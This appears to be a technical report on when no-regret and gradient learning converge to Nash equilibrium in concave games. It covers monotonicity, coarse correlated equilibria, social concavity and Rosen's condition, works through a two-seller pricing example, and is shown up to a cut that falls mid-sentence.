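# Convergence of no-regret learning to Nash equilibrium in concave games, and the effect of biased gradient estimates

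## Concave games, Nash equilibrium and regret

In a concave game, every player picks an action from a continuous range, such as a price or a quantity, and each player's payoff is a concave function of their own action. This means that if the other players' actions are fixed, the graph of a player's payoff against their own action never bends upward. Standard models of competition between firms have this form, as do models of bandwidth auctions and network traffic. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own action.

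Players often do not know the game they are in. A seller, for example, may see only its own prices and sales. The theory of learning in games therefore studies players who adjust their actions over time, most simply by taking small steps in whichever direction seems to raise their payoff. Such rules keep a player's regret low, meaning that in hindsight no single fixed action would have done much better. Low regret does not always lead to Nash equilibrium, and much of the theory concerns the conditions under which it does. Some of these conditions apply to the game and others to the estimates players use, which may be noisy, with errors that cancel over time, or biased, with errors that do not. Bias arises easily, for example when a seller fits a demand curve that leaves out rivals' prices, and it can change the point to which play converges.

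### The game and its equilibria

Player i chooses an action x_i from a set X_i and receives the payoff u_i(x), where x lists the actions of all the players. Each X_i is convex (any point between two allowed actions is also allowed) and compact (closed and bounded). The game is concave if each u_i is concave in x_i whatever the other players do. However, u_i need not be concave in the other players' actions, and most of the difficulty in later results comes from this.

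Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, defined concave games and proved that they always have an equilibrium. This result depends on the action sets being bounded. A single player who can choose any real number x and receives payoff x has no best action, and *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* (2020) notes that equilibria may not exist when action sets are unbounded.

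Linear payoffs are concave, so concave games include finite games in which players randomise. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, count every finite game among their examples. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, each player chooses probabilities over the three moves, and the expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. But a player whose linear payoff has zero slope is indifferent between all actions, so that player's own payoff gives no incentive to return to the equilibrium action.

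The central object in what follows is the payoff gradient. Player i's payoff gradient v_i(x) is the derivative of u_i with respect to x_i alone, and v(x) is the vector of all the players' payoff gradients. At a Nash equilibrium x* no player can move uphill within the allowed set, so v_i(x*) · (x_i − x_i*) ≤ 0 for every allowed x_i. Adding these conditions over the players gives a single statement about the whole game:

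⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed x.

The brackets denote the inner product (multiply matching components and add). This condition is called a variational inequality. Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that the converse also holds in a concave game, so the Nash equilibria are exactly the solutions of the inequality. Changing one player's action at a time recovers the separate conditions from the inequality, and a point with no uphill direction is a global maximum of a concave payoff. If x* lies in the interior of the action sets, the inequality reduces to v(x*) = 0. On the boundary, a gradient may be nonzero if it points outward.

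### Two sellers

Two sellers with zero costs set prices p_1 and p_2 between 0 and 1. Seller i sells

q_i = 1 − p_i + 0.5 p_j,

where p_j is the other seller's price. A seller who raises its price by 0.1 loses 0.1 units of sales, and half of that goes to the rival. These are the parameters that Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, use in their two-firm simulations.

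Profit is p_i(1 − p_i + 0.5 p_j), and the payoff gradient is

v_i = 1 − 2p_i + 0.5 p_j.

Setting the derivative to zero gives seller i's best response, 0.5 + 0.25 p_j. The sellers best respond to each other only when both charge 2/3, which is the Nash price. Each then sells 2/3 of a unit and earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

Suppose instead that one owner ran both shops and charged a common price p. Each shop would earn p(1 − 0.5p), which peaks at p = 1, the monopoly price. Each shop's sales fall to 0.5 and its profit rises to 0.5. For general linear demand a − b p_i + c p_j, Baek and colleagues give the Nash price as a/(2b − c) and the monopoly price as a/(2(b − c)).

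The monopoly price is not an equilibrium. With both prices at 1, each seller's gradient is −0.5, so either could gain by cutting its price slightly. A seller that drops to 0.75 raises its profit to 0.5625 and leaves its rival with 0.375. The variational inequality also fails at (1, 1), since the inner product of the gradient there with the move to (0.75, 1) is (−0.5)(−0.25) = 0.125, which is positive. The two benchmarks differ because a seller that maximizes only its own profit ignores how its price affects the other's revenue. The derivative of joint profit with respect to p_i is 1 − 2p_i + p_j, which exceeds the derivative of seller i's own profit by 0.5 p_j, the rate at which the other seller's revenue rises with p_i.

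### Regret and online gradient ascent

Player i's regret after T rounds is

max over x of Σ_t [u_i(x; the others' actions in round t) − u_i(actual play in round t)],

the amount by which the best single fixed action would have beaten what the player actually earned. A learning rule is "no-regret" if regret divided by T goes to zero.

Regret is calculated with the other players' actions left as they were. Two sellers who both charge 1 in every round each have a regret of 0.5625 − 0.5 = 0.0625 per round, even though each earns more than at the Nash price, because regret ignores how the rival would have responded to a price cut. If the players repeat a Nash equilibrium every round, each has zero regret. In *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021) focus on the converse, whether having no regret leads to Nash equilibrium.

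Most proofs work with a slightly larger quantity, linearised regret, which replaces each round's payoff curve by its tangent at the action played. A concave curve lies below its tangents, so

u_i(x; others) − u_i(actual play) ≤ v_i(actual play) · (x − x_i),

and linearised regret is at least as large as regret. The gap can be wide. For the two sellers stuck at 1, the tangent has slope −0.5 and promises a gain of 0.5 from cutting the price all the way to zero. The linearised regret is thus 0.5 per round, eight times the true figure.

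The standard method for keeping regret low is projected online gradient ascent. After each round the player takes a step along its own payoff gradient and, if the step leaves the allowed set, moves to the nearest allowed action:

x_i,t+1 = Π(x_i,t + η v_i(x_t)),

where η is the step size and Π the projection. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, introduced it for problems in which a player must act before seeing that round's payoff function, and applied it to repeated games.

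The proof that it works is short. Fix any action x for comparison. Projection never moves a point further from x, so expanding the square of the distance gives, with the player's index dropped,

|x_t+1 − x|² ≤ |x_t − x|² − 2η v · (x − x_t) + η²|v|².

Whenever x has a higher payoff than the player's action under the tangent approximation, the step moves the player closer to x, apart from a small error of order η². Since the distance cannot fall below zero, x cannot keep a large advantage for many rounds. Summing over the rounds shows that linearised regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηL²T/2, where D is the largest distance between two allowed actions and L is the largest size of the gradient. Setting η = D/(L√T) makes this bound DL√T, which is the bound in Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019).

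The regret bound holds wherever the gradients come from, so the rival may be another learner, a fixed rule or an adversary that sets its prices to do harm. In the duopoly D = 1 and the gradient lies between −1 and 1.5, so a seller that uses a step size of 1/150 for 10,000 rounds has a regret of at most 150, or 0.015 per round. A player who does not know T in advance can let the step size shrink like 1/√t, which makes the constant in the bound 50% larger. Growth of order √T is the best possible in the worst case, but regret in the duopoly can grow more slowly because each profit curve has a second derivative of −2. Step sizes of 1/(2t) then keep regret below about 6 over the same 10,000 rounds. With that schedule, each price is the best response to the average of the rival's past prices.

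### Monotone games

The regret bound concerns one player at a time. Whether the players together reach an equilibrium depends on how their gradients fit together, and the usual conditions compare v at two action profiles x and y through the inner product

⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩.

The game is monotone if this inner product is never positive. It is strictly monotone if the inner product is negative whenever x and y differ, and strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0, the inner product is at most −μ|x − y|². A game that is monotone but not strictly monotone is called merely monotone. Some authors, such as Mertikopoulos and Zhou, use "monotone" only for the strict case.

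When payoffs are smooth, monotonicity can be checked by averaging the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of v, with its transpose. The game is monotone if the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are never positive, and strongly monotone if they are always at most −μ. For the two sellers, the Jacobian has rows (−2, 0.5) and (0.5, −2) at every price. Its eigenvalues are −1.5, for changes that move both prices together, and −2.5, for changes that move them in opposite directions, so the duopoly is strongly monotone with μ = 1.5. This case is easy because the Jacobian is constant, which is rare. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking either concavity or monotonicity is NP-hard in general, even for payoffs that are cubic polynomials in a player's own action.

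Every monotone game is concave, because the definition of monotonicity reduces to concavity of a player's payoff when only that player's action changes. But a game with strictly concave payoffs need not be monotone. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and player i's payoff is −x_i² + 3x_i x_j. Each payoff has a second derivative of −2 in the player's own action, as in the duopoly. Yet the game has three equilibria, (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is +2 for the last two. The game is not monotone because the interaction term 3x_i x_j outweighs the curvature of each player's payoff in their own action.

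Textbook models can also fail Mertikopoulos and Zhou's matrix test. They consider firms that choose quantities, with a price that falls linearly in each firm's output at a rate specific to that firm. The game is always concave, but with two firms it fails the test once one firm's rate is more than about fourteen times the other's.

Rosen's term "strictly concave game" adds to the confusion because it refers to a condition on the game as a whole. He also called this condition diagonal strict concavity, and later authors call it strict monotonicity. In its general form, it allows a positive weight for each player. Rosen proved that a game satisfying the condition has exactly one equilibrium, to which a gradient dynamic converges. His theorem does not cover every game in which each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own action.

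*Second-Order Mirror Descent* (2021) notes that a strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, while the equilibria of a merely monotone game can fill a whole convex set. In an example equivalent to one in *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020), both players receive the payoff −½(x_1 + x_2)². Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action, the game is monotone, and every pair with x_1 + x_2 = 0 is an equilibrium. Payoffs in a merely monotone game can also be linear in each player's own action. If one player receives x_1 x_2 and the other loses it, then v = (x_2, −x_1), and the inner product in the monotonicity condition is zero for every pair of profiles.

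### What it means for play to converge

A claim that learning "converges" can refer to the distribution of play, the time average or the last iterate. The distribution of play is how often each combination of actions has occurred. The time average is the mean of all actions so far, and the last iterate is the action played in the latest round.

Suppose the two sellers both charge 1/2 in odd rounds and 5/6 in even rounds. The distribution of play converges, with half its weight on each pair of prices, and the time average tends to 2/3, the Nash price. The last iterate never converges, and the sellers earn about 0.431 per round on average instead of the 0.444 they would earn at the Nash price. Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018) point out in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games* that averaging is harmless in optimisation, where the trial points are only a means to an answer, whereas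 in a game the actions played determine what the players earn.

In finite games, low regret by itself drives the distribution of play towards the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as Hsieh and colleagues recall. These are joint distributions from which no player gains by committing beforehand to one fixed action. The alternating sellers' play is outside that set, because either seller would gain about 0.014 per round by committing to 2/3. In two-player zero-sum games, low regret also makes the time averages of play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a standard fact that appears in *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025).

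Convergence of the last iterate is the strongest of these properties and implies the other two. In the duopoly, the last iterate converges when both sellers use gradient ascent with a small constant step. With η = 0.1 and both prices starting at 1, both fall to 0.95 and then to 0.9075. Each round removes 15 per cent of the remaining distance to the equilibrium price of 2/3, which is the step size times the eigenvalue 1.5.

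## What low regret guarantees by itself

Gradient ascent brings the two sellers to the Nash price because of how it updates their prices. Low regret is a weaker property that a player can have without following gradients, and by itself it constrains only the distribution of play.

### From regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

Let σ_T be the distribution of play after T rounds. A player's average payoff is the expected payoff under σ_T, and dividing the regret formula by T gives

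regret_i / T = max over x of E[u_i(x; the others' actions) − u_i(actual play)],

where E is the average over σ_T. In a coarse correlated equilibrium the right-hand side is at most zero for every player. If every player's average regret is at most ε, then nobody could have gained more than ε by committing to a fixed action, so σ_T meets the definition up to an error of ε. Up to this point the argument only rewrites the definition of regret.

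Because the action sets are compact, every sequence of distributions over them has a convergent subsequence. Because payoffs are continuous, the inequality still holds in the limit, with ε equal to zero. Every limit of the distribution of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the distribution may keep moving within the set of these equilibria without converging to one.

Low regret does not, in general, guarantee anything stronger than convergence to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, because learners with low regret can reproduce any member of that set. For any coarse correlated equilibrium σ, there is a schedule of action profiles whose long-run frequencies match σ. Suppose each player follows the schedule, but switches permanently to online gradient ascent if anyone else departs from it. While everyone follows the schedule, each player's average regret tends to zero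 or a negative value. After a departure, gradient ascent keeps further regret to order √T. The rule therefore has no regret against any opponents, and if all players use it, the distribution of play converges to σ. The rule is contrived, but a theorem about every no-regret method has to cover it.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if the players' actions are statistically independent, so the two sets differ only because of correlation. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, interpret the correlation as the work of an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, that chooses actions for the players. The coarse correlated equilibria are the outcomes the intermediary can sustain if it cannot punish a player who opts out. Learners can correlate their actions without an intermediary because they all react to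 the same history.

### A strongly monotone game in which low regret is not enough

Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and player i's payoff is

u_i = −x_i² + 1.5 x_i x_j.

Player i's payoff gradient is −2x_i + 1.5x_j, and the Jacobian of the two players' gradients has eigenvalues −0.5 and −3.5. The game is therefore strongly monotone with μ = 0.5, and its only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players' payoffs are zero.

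If the players alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each earns −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 in every round. A player who always chose a fixed action x instead would face a rival who plays 1 in half of the rounds and −1 in the other half, so the interaction terms would cancel and the average payoff would be −x². The best fixed action is 0, which earns 0, so regret is −0.5 per round. The alternation is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although neither player ever comes near the Nash action.

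The time average of this play is 0, the Nash action, but only because the play is symmetric. Suppose the players instead choose (1, 1) in 97 of every 100 rounds and (−1, −1) in the other three. They still earn 0.5 per round. The rival's average action is now 0.94, and the best fixed reply to it is 0.705, which earns about 0.497. Regret is therefore still slightly negative, even though the time average is 0.94 rather than 0.

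The actions 1 and −1 are also strictly dominated. Whatever the rival does, 0.75 earns at least 0.0625 more than 1, and by symmetry −0.75 earns at least 0.0625 more than −1. The best response to any action lies between −0.75 and 0.75, and repeatedly discarding dominated actions leaves only 0. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, observe that a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its weight on strictly dominated actions, so convergence to the set of these equilibria may reveal very little about what players do. They also show that in dominance-solvable two-player finite games, no-regret rules reach Nash equilibrium if they choose only among the actions a player regrets not having played more often.

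When play alternates between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), each player's linearised regret is +0.5 per round, while true regret is −0.5. At (1, 1) each player's gradient is −0.5, so the linearised gain from switching to x is −0.5(x − 1). At (−1, −1) the gradient is 0.5 and the linearised gain is 0.5(x + 1). These average 0.5 for every x. The two regrets differ because in this game the tangent lies above the payoff curve by the square of the distance moved, which is 1 for a move from 1 or −1 to 0.

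Online gradient ascent keeps linearised regret low, so it cannot alternate in this way. A player at 1 who sees a gradient of −0.5 takes a small step down instead of jumping to −1. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, argues that low regret can be too weak to explain why gradient ascent converges, and derives further constraints that gradient play satisfies. These constraints come from tracking a smooth function h of the players' actions. Each small step changes h by roughly the step size times the inner product of h's gradient with the payoff gradient. Since h is bounded, this inner product must average out to zero over time, leaving aside complications at the boundary. In the example, let h be −x_i²/2. The inner product is 0.5 at both points of the alternation, so gradient players could not keep alternating between them.

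### Correlated equilibrium

A stronger notion of regret also excludes the alternation. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains from any rule that replaces each of their actions by another, such as "whenever I would play 1, play 0.75 instead". One such rule replaces every action by the same one, which amounts to committing to a fixed action, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium. The alternation is not, because replacing 1 by 0.75 and −1 by −0.75 raises a player's payoff from 0.5 to 0.5625.

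Strict monotonicity makes the correlated equilibrium unique. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, proved uniqueness for games with a strictly concave potential, meaning a single strictly concave function whose gradient is v. The example has such a potential, −x_1² − x_2² + 1.5x_1x_2. Ui (2008), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Concave Games*, extended the result to strictly monotone games, which need not have a potential.

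A short argument shows why. Let x* be the Nash equilibrium and σ any correlated equilibrium. One replacement rule open to player i is to move every action a small fraction of the way towards x_i*. Since this cannot pay under σ, the average of v_i(x) · (x_i* − x_i) is at most zero. Adding over the players gives

E⟨v(x), x* − x⟩ ≤ 0.

But strict monotonicity and the variational inequality at x* together make ⟨v(x), x* − x⟩ positive at every x other than x*, so σ must put all its weight on x*. Low linearised regret leads to the same inequality, so it forces convergence under Rosen's condition.

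Some learning rules do lead to correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, gave one for finite games called regret-matching, in which a player switches from the current action to each alternative with probability proportional to the regret for not having played it. *Online Monotone Games* (2017) credits Gordon, Greenwald and Marks (2008) with the corresponding result for games with continuous actions. However, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proved that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard in concave games with many-dimensional actions, if the answer may mix over only polynomially many action profiles. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general algorithm. The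 result holds for two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own actions. It doesn't apply to strictly monotone games, because their only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, which gradient methods can find.

### Social concavity

For ordinary low regret to lead to Nash equilibrium, the game needs more structure. Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav (2009), in *On the Convergence of Regret Minimization Dynamics in Concave Games*, found a sufficient condition. A game is socially concave if

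- for some positive weights α_i that sum to one, the weighted total payoff Σ_i α_i u_i(x) is concave in the whole action profile x, and
- each u_i is convex in the other players' actions.

Strict social concavity requires the total to be strictly concave. Their theorem, in the form that Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, give it, concerns the time-average profile x̂. It states that no player can gain more than

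(1/α_min) Σ_j α_j regret_j / T

by deviating from x̂, where α_min is the smallest weight. So if regret is low, the time average is nearly a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose player k plays some action y against the others' average actions. Because u_k is convex in the others' actions, player k's payoff is at most the average of what y would have earned against their actual actions, which is at most player k's average payoff plus average regret. The same bound holds for every other player j, with y replaced by j's own average action. The weighted sum of these bounds has the weighted total of average payoffs plus the weighted average regrets on its right-hand side. Because the weighted total payoff is concave, the weighted total of average payoffs is at most the weighted total payoff at x̂, the profile of average actions. The terms for the players other than k then cancel, leaving the bound on player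 k's gain from switching to y. *Online Monotone Games* adds that average payoffs also approach the Nash payoffs.

Social concavity is a stronger condition than monotonicity. With equal weights and smooth payoffs, the Jacobian of v plus its transpose equals the second-derivative matrix of the total payoff minus positive semidefinite matrices. Those matrices are positive semidefinite because each player's payoff is concave in their own action and convex in the others' actions. Since the total payoff is concave, the Jacobian plus its transpose has no positive eigenvalues, and the game is monotone. The converse fails because the alternating example is monotone but not socially concave. Its total payoff contains 3x_1x_2, which outweighs −x_1² − x_2² when x_1 = x_2, and no choice of weights makes the weighted total concave.

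Several standard models satisfy the condition. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) lists linear Cournot games (where firms choose quantities), linear resource allocation and TCP congestion control. Madmon and colleagues study publishers who edit documents to win exposure from a search engine, where each document's exposure is proportional to a decreasing function of its distance from what users want. They prove that every such game is socially concave if this function is concave. If it is not, they prove that some of the games are not even concave.

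Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, use the Cournot case to study firms that hand their decisions to no-regret algorithms. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each firm has a cost of 1/2 per unit. Time averages converge to an output of 1/6 per firm, where each earns 1/36. But the algorithms converge to the equilibrium of the game their owners describe. If one firm tells its algorithm that its cost is 3/8, its algorithm produces more, the rival's produces less, and the firm's true profit rises to 1/32. If both firms choose their reports strategically, both report a cost of 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

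The same example shows why the theorem is about time averages. Suppose the two firms alternate between outputs of (1/4, 1/12) and (1/12, 1/4). Total output is always 1/3 and each firm earns 1/36 on average. No fixed output would have earned more, so regret is exactly zero, yet the firms never play the Nash outputs. Harks and von Falkenhausen (2018), in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox*, prove that coarse correlated equilibria in Cournot markets with linear prices and convex costs are "essentially unique". That qualification, or a similar one, is necessary when costs are linear, as here, because the alternation matches the Nash equilibrium in total output and average profits but not in the distribution of play.

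### When the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique

If a game has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is also the only Nash equilibrium, and every no-regret method drives the distribution of play to it. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg give a test for this. Fix a profile x* and define

Φ(x) = Σ_i γ_i [u_i(x) − u_i(x_i*; the others' actions in x)]

with positive weights γ_i. If Φ is negative at every x other than x*, then x* is the unique coarse correlated equilibrium. Any distribution with weight away from x* makes the average of Φ negative, so at least one player would do better by committing to x_i*. In finite games the test is also necessary for a unique equilibrium without randomisation, and in symmetric games equal weights suffice.

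Strictly socially concave games pass the test. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg credit this result to Hart and Mas-Colell (2015), in *Markets, Correlation, and Regret-Matching*. With γ_i = α_i, Φ is a strictly concave function minus a convex one, so it is strictly concave. Its gradient at x* consists of the players' own payoff gradients, scaled by the weights. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can increase their payoff to first order by moving in any feasible direction, so x* is the maximum of Φ, where Φ is zero.

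Some games pass without being strictly socially concave. In a Tullock contest two players spend efforts a_1 and a_2 on a prize worth 1, and each receives a share equal to their share of total effort. At the Nash equilibrium both spend 1/4. One might expect the players to hold their efforts down together and split the prize cheaply. But with a* = (1/4, 1/4) and equal weights, Φ separates into one term for each player,

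3/4 − a_i − 1/(1 + 4a_i),

which reaches its maximum of zero only at a_i = 1/4. So no distribution with lower effort survives as a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The test also gives the boundary in the quadratic example when the coefficient 1.5 is replaced by c, so that payoffs are −x_i² + c x_i x_j. Then Φ is −x_1² − x_2² + 2c x_1x_2, which is negative away from the origin exactly when −1 < c < 1. The game is strongly monotone whenever −2 < c < 2. For 1 ≤ c < 2, the correlated equilibrium is unique but the coarse correlated equilibrium is not, since the alternation earns c − 1 per round and no fixed action earns more than zero. In *Improving Nash by Coarse Correlation*, Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) studied two-player games with quadratic payoffs and found that coarse correlated equilibria can give the players a higher total payoff than Nash equilibrium does.

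### The price duopoly

The two sellers fall on the safe side of the boundary. Their total profit is

p_1 + p_2 − p_1² − p_2² + p_1p_2,

whose second-derivative matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −3, so it is strictly concave. Each seller's profit is linear in the rival's price, and a linear function is convex. The duopoly is therefore strictly socially concave with equal weights, and both sellers charging 2/3 is its only coarse correlated equilibrium.

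Low regret also limits how far prices can be, on average, from the equilibrium price of 2/3. Let d_i be seller i's price minus 2/3. In any round, charging 2/3 instead would have earned seller i an extra d_i² − 0.5d_id_j. The two sellers' extra profits add up to d_1² + d_2² − d_1d_2, which is at least half of d_1² + d_2². So if each seller's regret is at most ε per round, the average of d_1² + d_2² is at most 4ε. Step sizes of 1/(2t) kept regret below about 6 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.0006 per round. Any two methods with regret this low keep the sellers' prices within about 0.035 of 2/3, in root mean square over both sellers and all rounds.

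In this pricing game, vanishing regret rules out collusion in most rounds, whatever algorithms the sellers use. Anagnostides and colleagues remark that vanishing regret alone can still permit collusive behaviour, which is true in other games. In this game, sellers who keep both prices near 1 cannot have vanishing regret when it is measured against their true profits. The last iterate still need not converge. For example, a seller who charges the monopoly price of 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 2/3 otherwise, has vanishing regret against a rival who always charges 2/3, but keeps returning to the monopoly price.

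The result also does not depend on the particular numbers. For demand a − b p_i + c p_j with positive b and c, total profit is strictly concave exactly when c is less than b, meaning that an equal rise in both prices reduces each seller's sales. The same condition makes the monopoly price finite. Monotonicity requires only that c be at most 2b.

### Two-player zero-sum games

A two-player zero-sum game with concave payoffs is socially concave, because the payoffs sum to zero and each player's payoff is the negative of the other's concave payoff. The theorem of Even-Dar and colleagues therefore applies, so time averages of no-regret play approach Nash equilibrium in these games. In finite zero-sum games, the sum of the two players' average regrets equals the duality gap of their average play, as Viossat and Zapechelnyuk note. This gap is the most player 1 could earn against player 2's average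 play, minus the least player 1's average play could earn against any strategy of player 2. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

Total payoff in two-player zero-sum games is constant and therefore not strictly concave, so the distribution of play can remain far from Nash. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg point out that in rock-paper-scissors, an equal mixture of the three ties is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because both players earn zero and would also earn zero by switching to any fixed move. In two-player zero-sum games, Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide in payoffs and in how often each player uses each action, but not in the joint distribution. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) states that they coincide, which is true only in the first two respects.

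The same thing can happen with continuous actions, for example when one player again receives x_1x_2 and the other loses it, but actions now range between −1 and 1. If the players visit the four corners of the square in turn, both have zero regret and the time average is the equilibrium (0, 0), but every round is as far from it as the game allows. If instead each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own action, with second derivative at most −μ, the players' combined gain from switching to their equilibrium actions is at least μ/2 times the squared distance of play from equilibrium. Low regret then keeps play close to equilibrium in almost every round. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (2023) draws this conclusion for any no-regret algorithm and notes that it fails badly in merely monotone games, where even gradient methods can cycle.

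## Rosen's condition for the convergence of gradient learning

Low regret keeps the two sellers near the Nash price because their game is strictly socially concave. When players follow their payoff gradients, the last iterate itself converges in a wider class of games, which Rosen described in 1965.

### Diagonal strict concavity

Give each player i a positive weight r_i. A game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of weights,

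Σ_i r_i (v_i(x) − v_i(y)) · (x_i − y_i) < 0

for every two different action profiles x and y. With equal weights this is strict monotonicity.

Rosen's uniqueness theorem has a short proof. If x and y were distinct equilibria, no player could gain at either one by changing only their own action, so v_i(x) · (y_i − x_i) ≤ 0 and v_i(y) · (x_i − y_i) ≤ 0. If we add these inequalities, multiply by r_i and sum over the players, we find that the sum in Rosen's condition is at least zero, which contradicts the condition. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, point out that the argument also works for unbounded action sets, provided an equilibrium exists.

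Some games fail the unweighted condition but satisfy Rosen's condition with suitable weights. One is the earlier quantity-setting model when the firms' outputs lower the price at very unequal rates b_i. If each firm's weight is its rate, the weighted Jacobian has entries −2b_i² on the diagonal and −b_i b_j elsewhere. This matrix is symmetric and negative definite for any number of firms and any positive rates, so the game satisfies Rosen's condition. Using these weights in effect means measuring each firm's output by how far it lowers the price.

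Rosen's matrix test multiplies each player's rows of the Jacobian by that player's weight and adds the transpose. If the result is negative definite at every profile, the game is diagonally strictly concave. Altman and colleagues consider a Tullock contest between two players who spend b_1 and b_2. They show that no choice of weights passes the test, but leave open whether the game is diagonally strictly concave. The test fails where one player spends nothing. If player 2 spends nothing, player 1 wins the whole prize with any positive spending, so the derivative of player 1's share is zero along that edge. Wherever both players spend something, equal weights give a diagonal matrix with entries −2b_2/(b_1 + b_2)³ and −2b_1/(b_1 + b_2)³, and the game is strictly monotone there.

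Rosen also allowed constraints that tie the players' actions together. If players claim shares of a pie, each wants as much as possible, and the claims can't add up to more than the whole, then every division that uses up the pie is an equilibrium, because no player can claim more while the others' claims stay fixed. To select among such equilibria, Rosen defined the normalised equilibrium, in which the players' marginal values of relaxing the shared constraint are in fixed proportions set by the weights. For each choice of weights that satisfies his condition, there is exactly one normalised equilibrium. From here on, this report assumes that the actions available to each player don't depend on what the others do.

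### Why the distance to equilibrium falls

In Rosen's dynamic model, each player's action moves continuously in the direction of the player's payoff gradient, except that it stops at the edge of the allowed set. Take equal weights first, and let x* be the equilibrium. While play is inside the action sets, half the squared distance to x* changes at the rate

⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ ⟨v(x) − v(x*), x − x*⟩ < 0.

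The first step uses the variational inequality at x*, and the second uses strict monotonicity. At the boundary of the strategy set, the projection removes the outward part of the movement, which could only have taken play further from x*. The distance to x* therefore falls until play reaches it. In a strongly monotone game, the distance falls at least as fast as e^(−μt).

Unequal weights change only how distance to the equilibrium is measured. If player i moves at speed s_i, the quantity that decreases is Σ_i (r_i/s_i)|x_i − x_i*|², so the players need not know the weights or agree on a common speed. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, credit Arrow and Hurwicz (1960) with an earlier result, that gradient play converges in generalised zero-sum games with strictly concave payoffs.

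For players who act in rounds, the same inequality connects distance to regret. A player's linearised regret is at least the linearised gain from switching to x_i* in every round. Adding up over players, and using strong monotonicity in each round, gives

Σ_i linearised regret_i ≥ μ Σ_t |x_t − x*|².

Players with low linearised regret must therefore play close to equilibrium in most rounds, even if they use different methods. In the duopoly, μ is 1.5 and each seller's linearised regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 150, by the earlier bound, so the average squared distance from equilibrium is at most 300/(1.5 × 10,000) = 0.02. Prices are then within about 0.1 of the equilibrium price of 2/3 in root mean square.

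That bound is on an average over rounds, and it is loose. A more direct argument covers the last iterate. A projected gradient step leaves x* where it is, and projection never moves two points further apart. Expanding the square then gives

|x_t+1 − x*|² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²ℓ²) |x_t − x*|²,

where ℓ is the largest ratio between a change in v and the change in x that causes it. If η is less than 2μ/ℓ², the factor in brackets is below one and the error shrinks geometrically.

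For the two sellers ℓ is 2.5, so with η = 0.1 the bound guarantees that the distance shrinks by a factor of at least 0.873 in each round. From a common starting price of 1 the true factor is 0.85, as before, and the price after t rounds is

2/3 + (1/3) × 0.85^t,

which is 0.815 after five rounds, 0.732 after ten and 0.680 after twenty. After 25 rounds it is within one per cent of the Nash price. Each seller's linearised regret stays below 3 however long they continue. If the sellers start at 1 and 1/3 instead, their errors are opposite and shrink by a factor of 0.75.

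A larger step would converge faster here. With η = 0.5, the update p_i + 0.5(1 − 2p_i + 0.5p_j) equals 0.5 + 0.25p_j, the best response to the rival's last price, and the error falls by three quarters each round. The general bound does not cover a step this large, but in this game prices that start close to 2/3 converge to it for every step size below 0.8.

### Rates under weaker conditions

Strong monotonicity makes the geometric rate possible. In strictly monotone games that are not strongly monotone, gradient play can be arbitrarily slow, as *Finite-Time Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Agent Learning in Games* observes. For example, if a single player has payoff −x⁴/4, the gradient is −x³, and with small constant steps the distance to the maximum falls only in proportion to 1/√t. If the payoff is −x²²/22, the distance falls like t^(−1/20), so halving it takes about a million times as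 many rounds. Both payoffs are strictly concave, but they are so flat near the maximum that the gradient there is almost zero.

The same paper proves a rate for a class that can have many equilibria. A game is cocoercive if, for some λ > 0,

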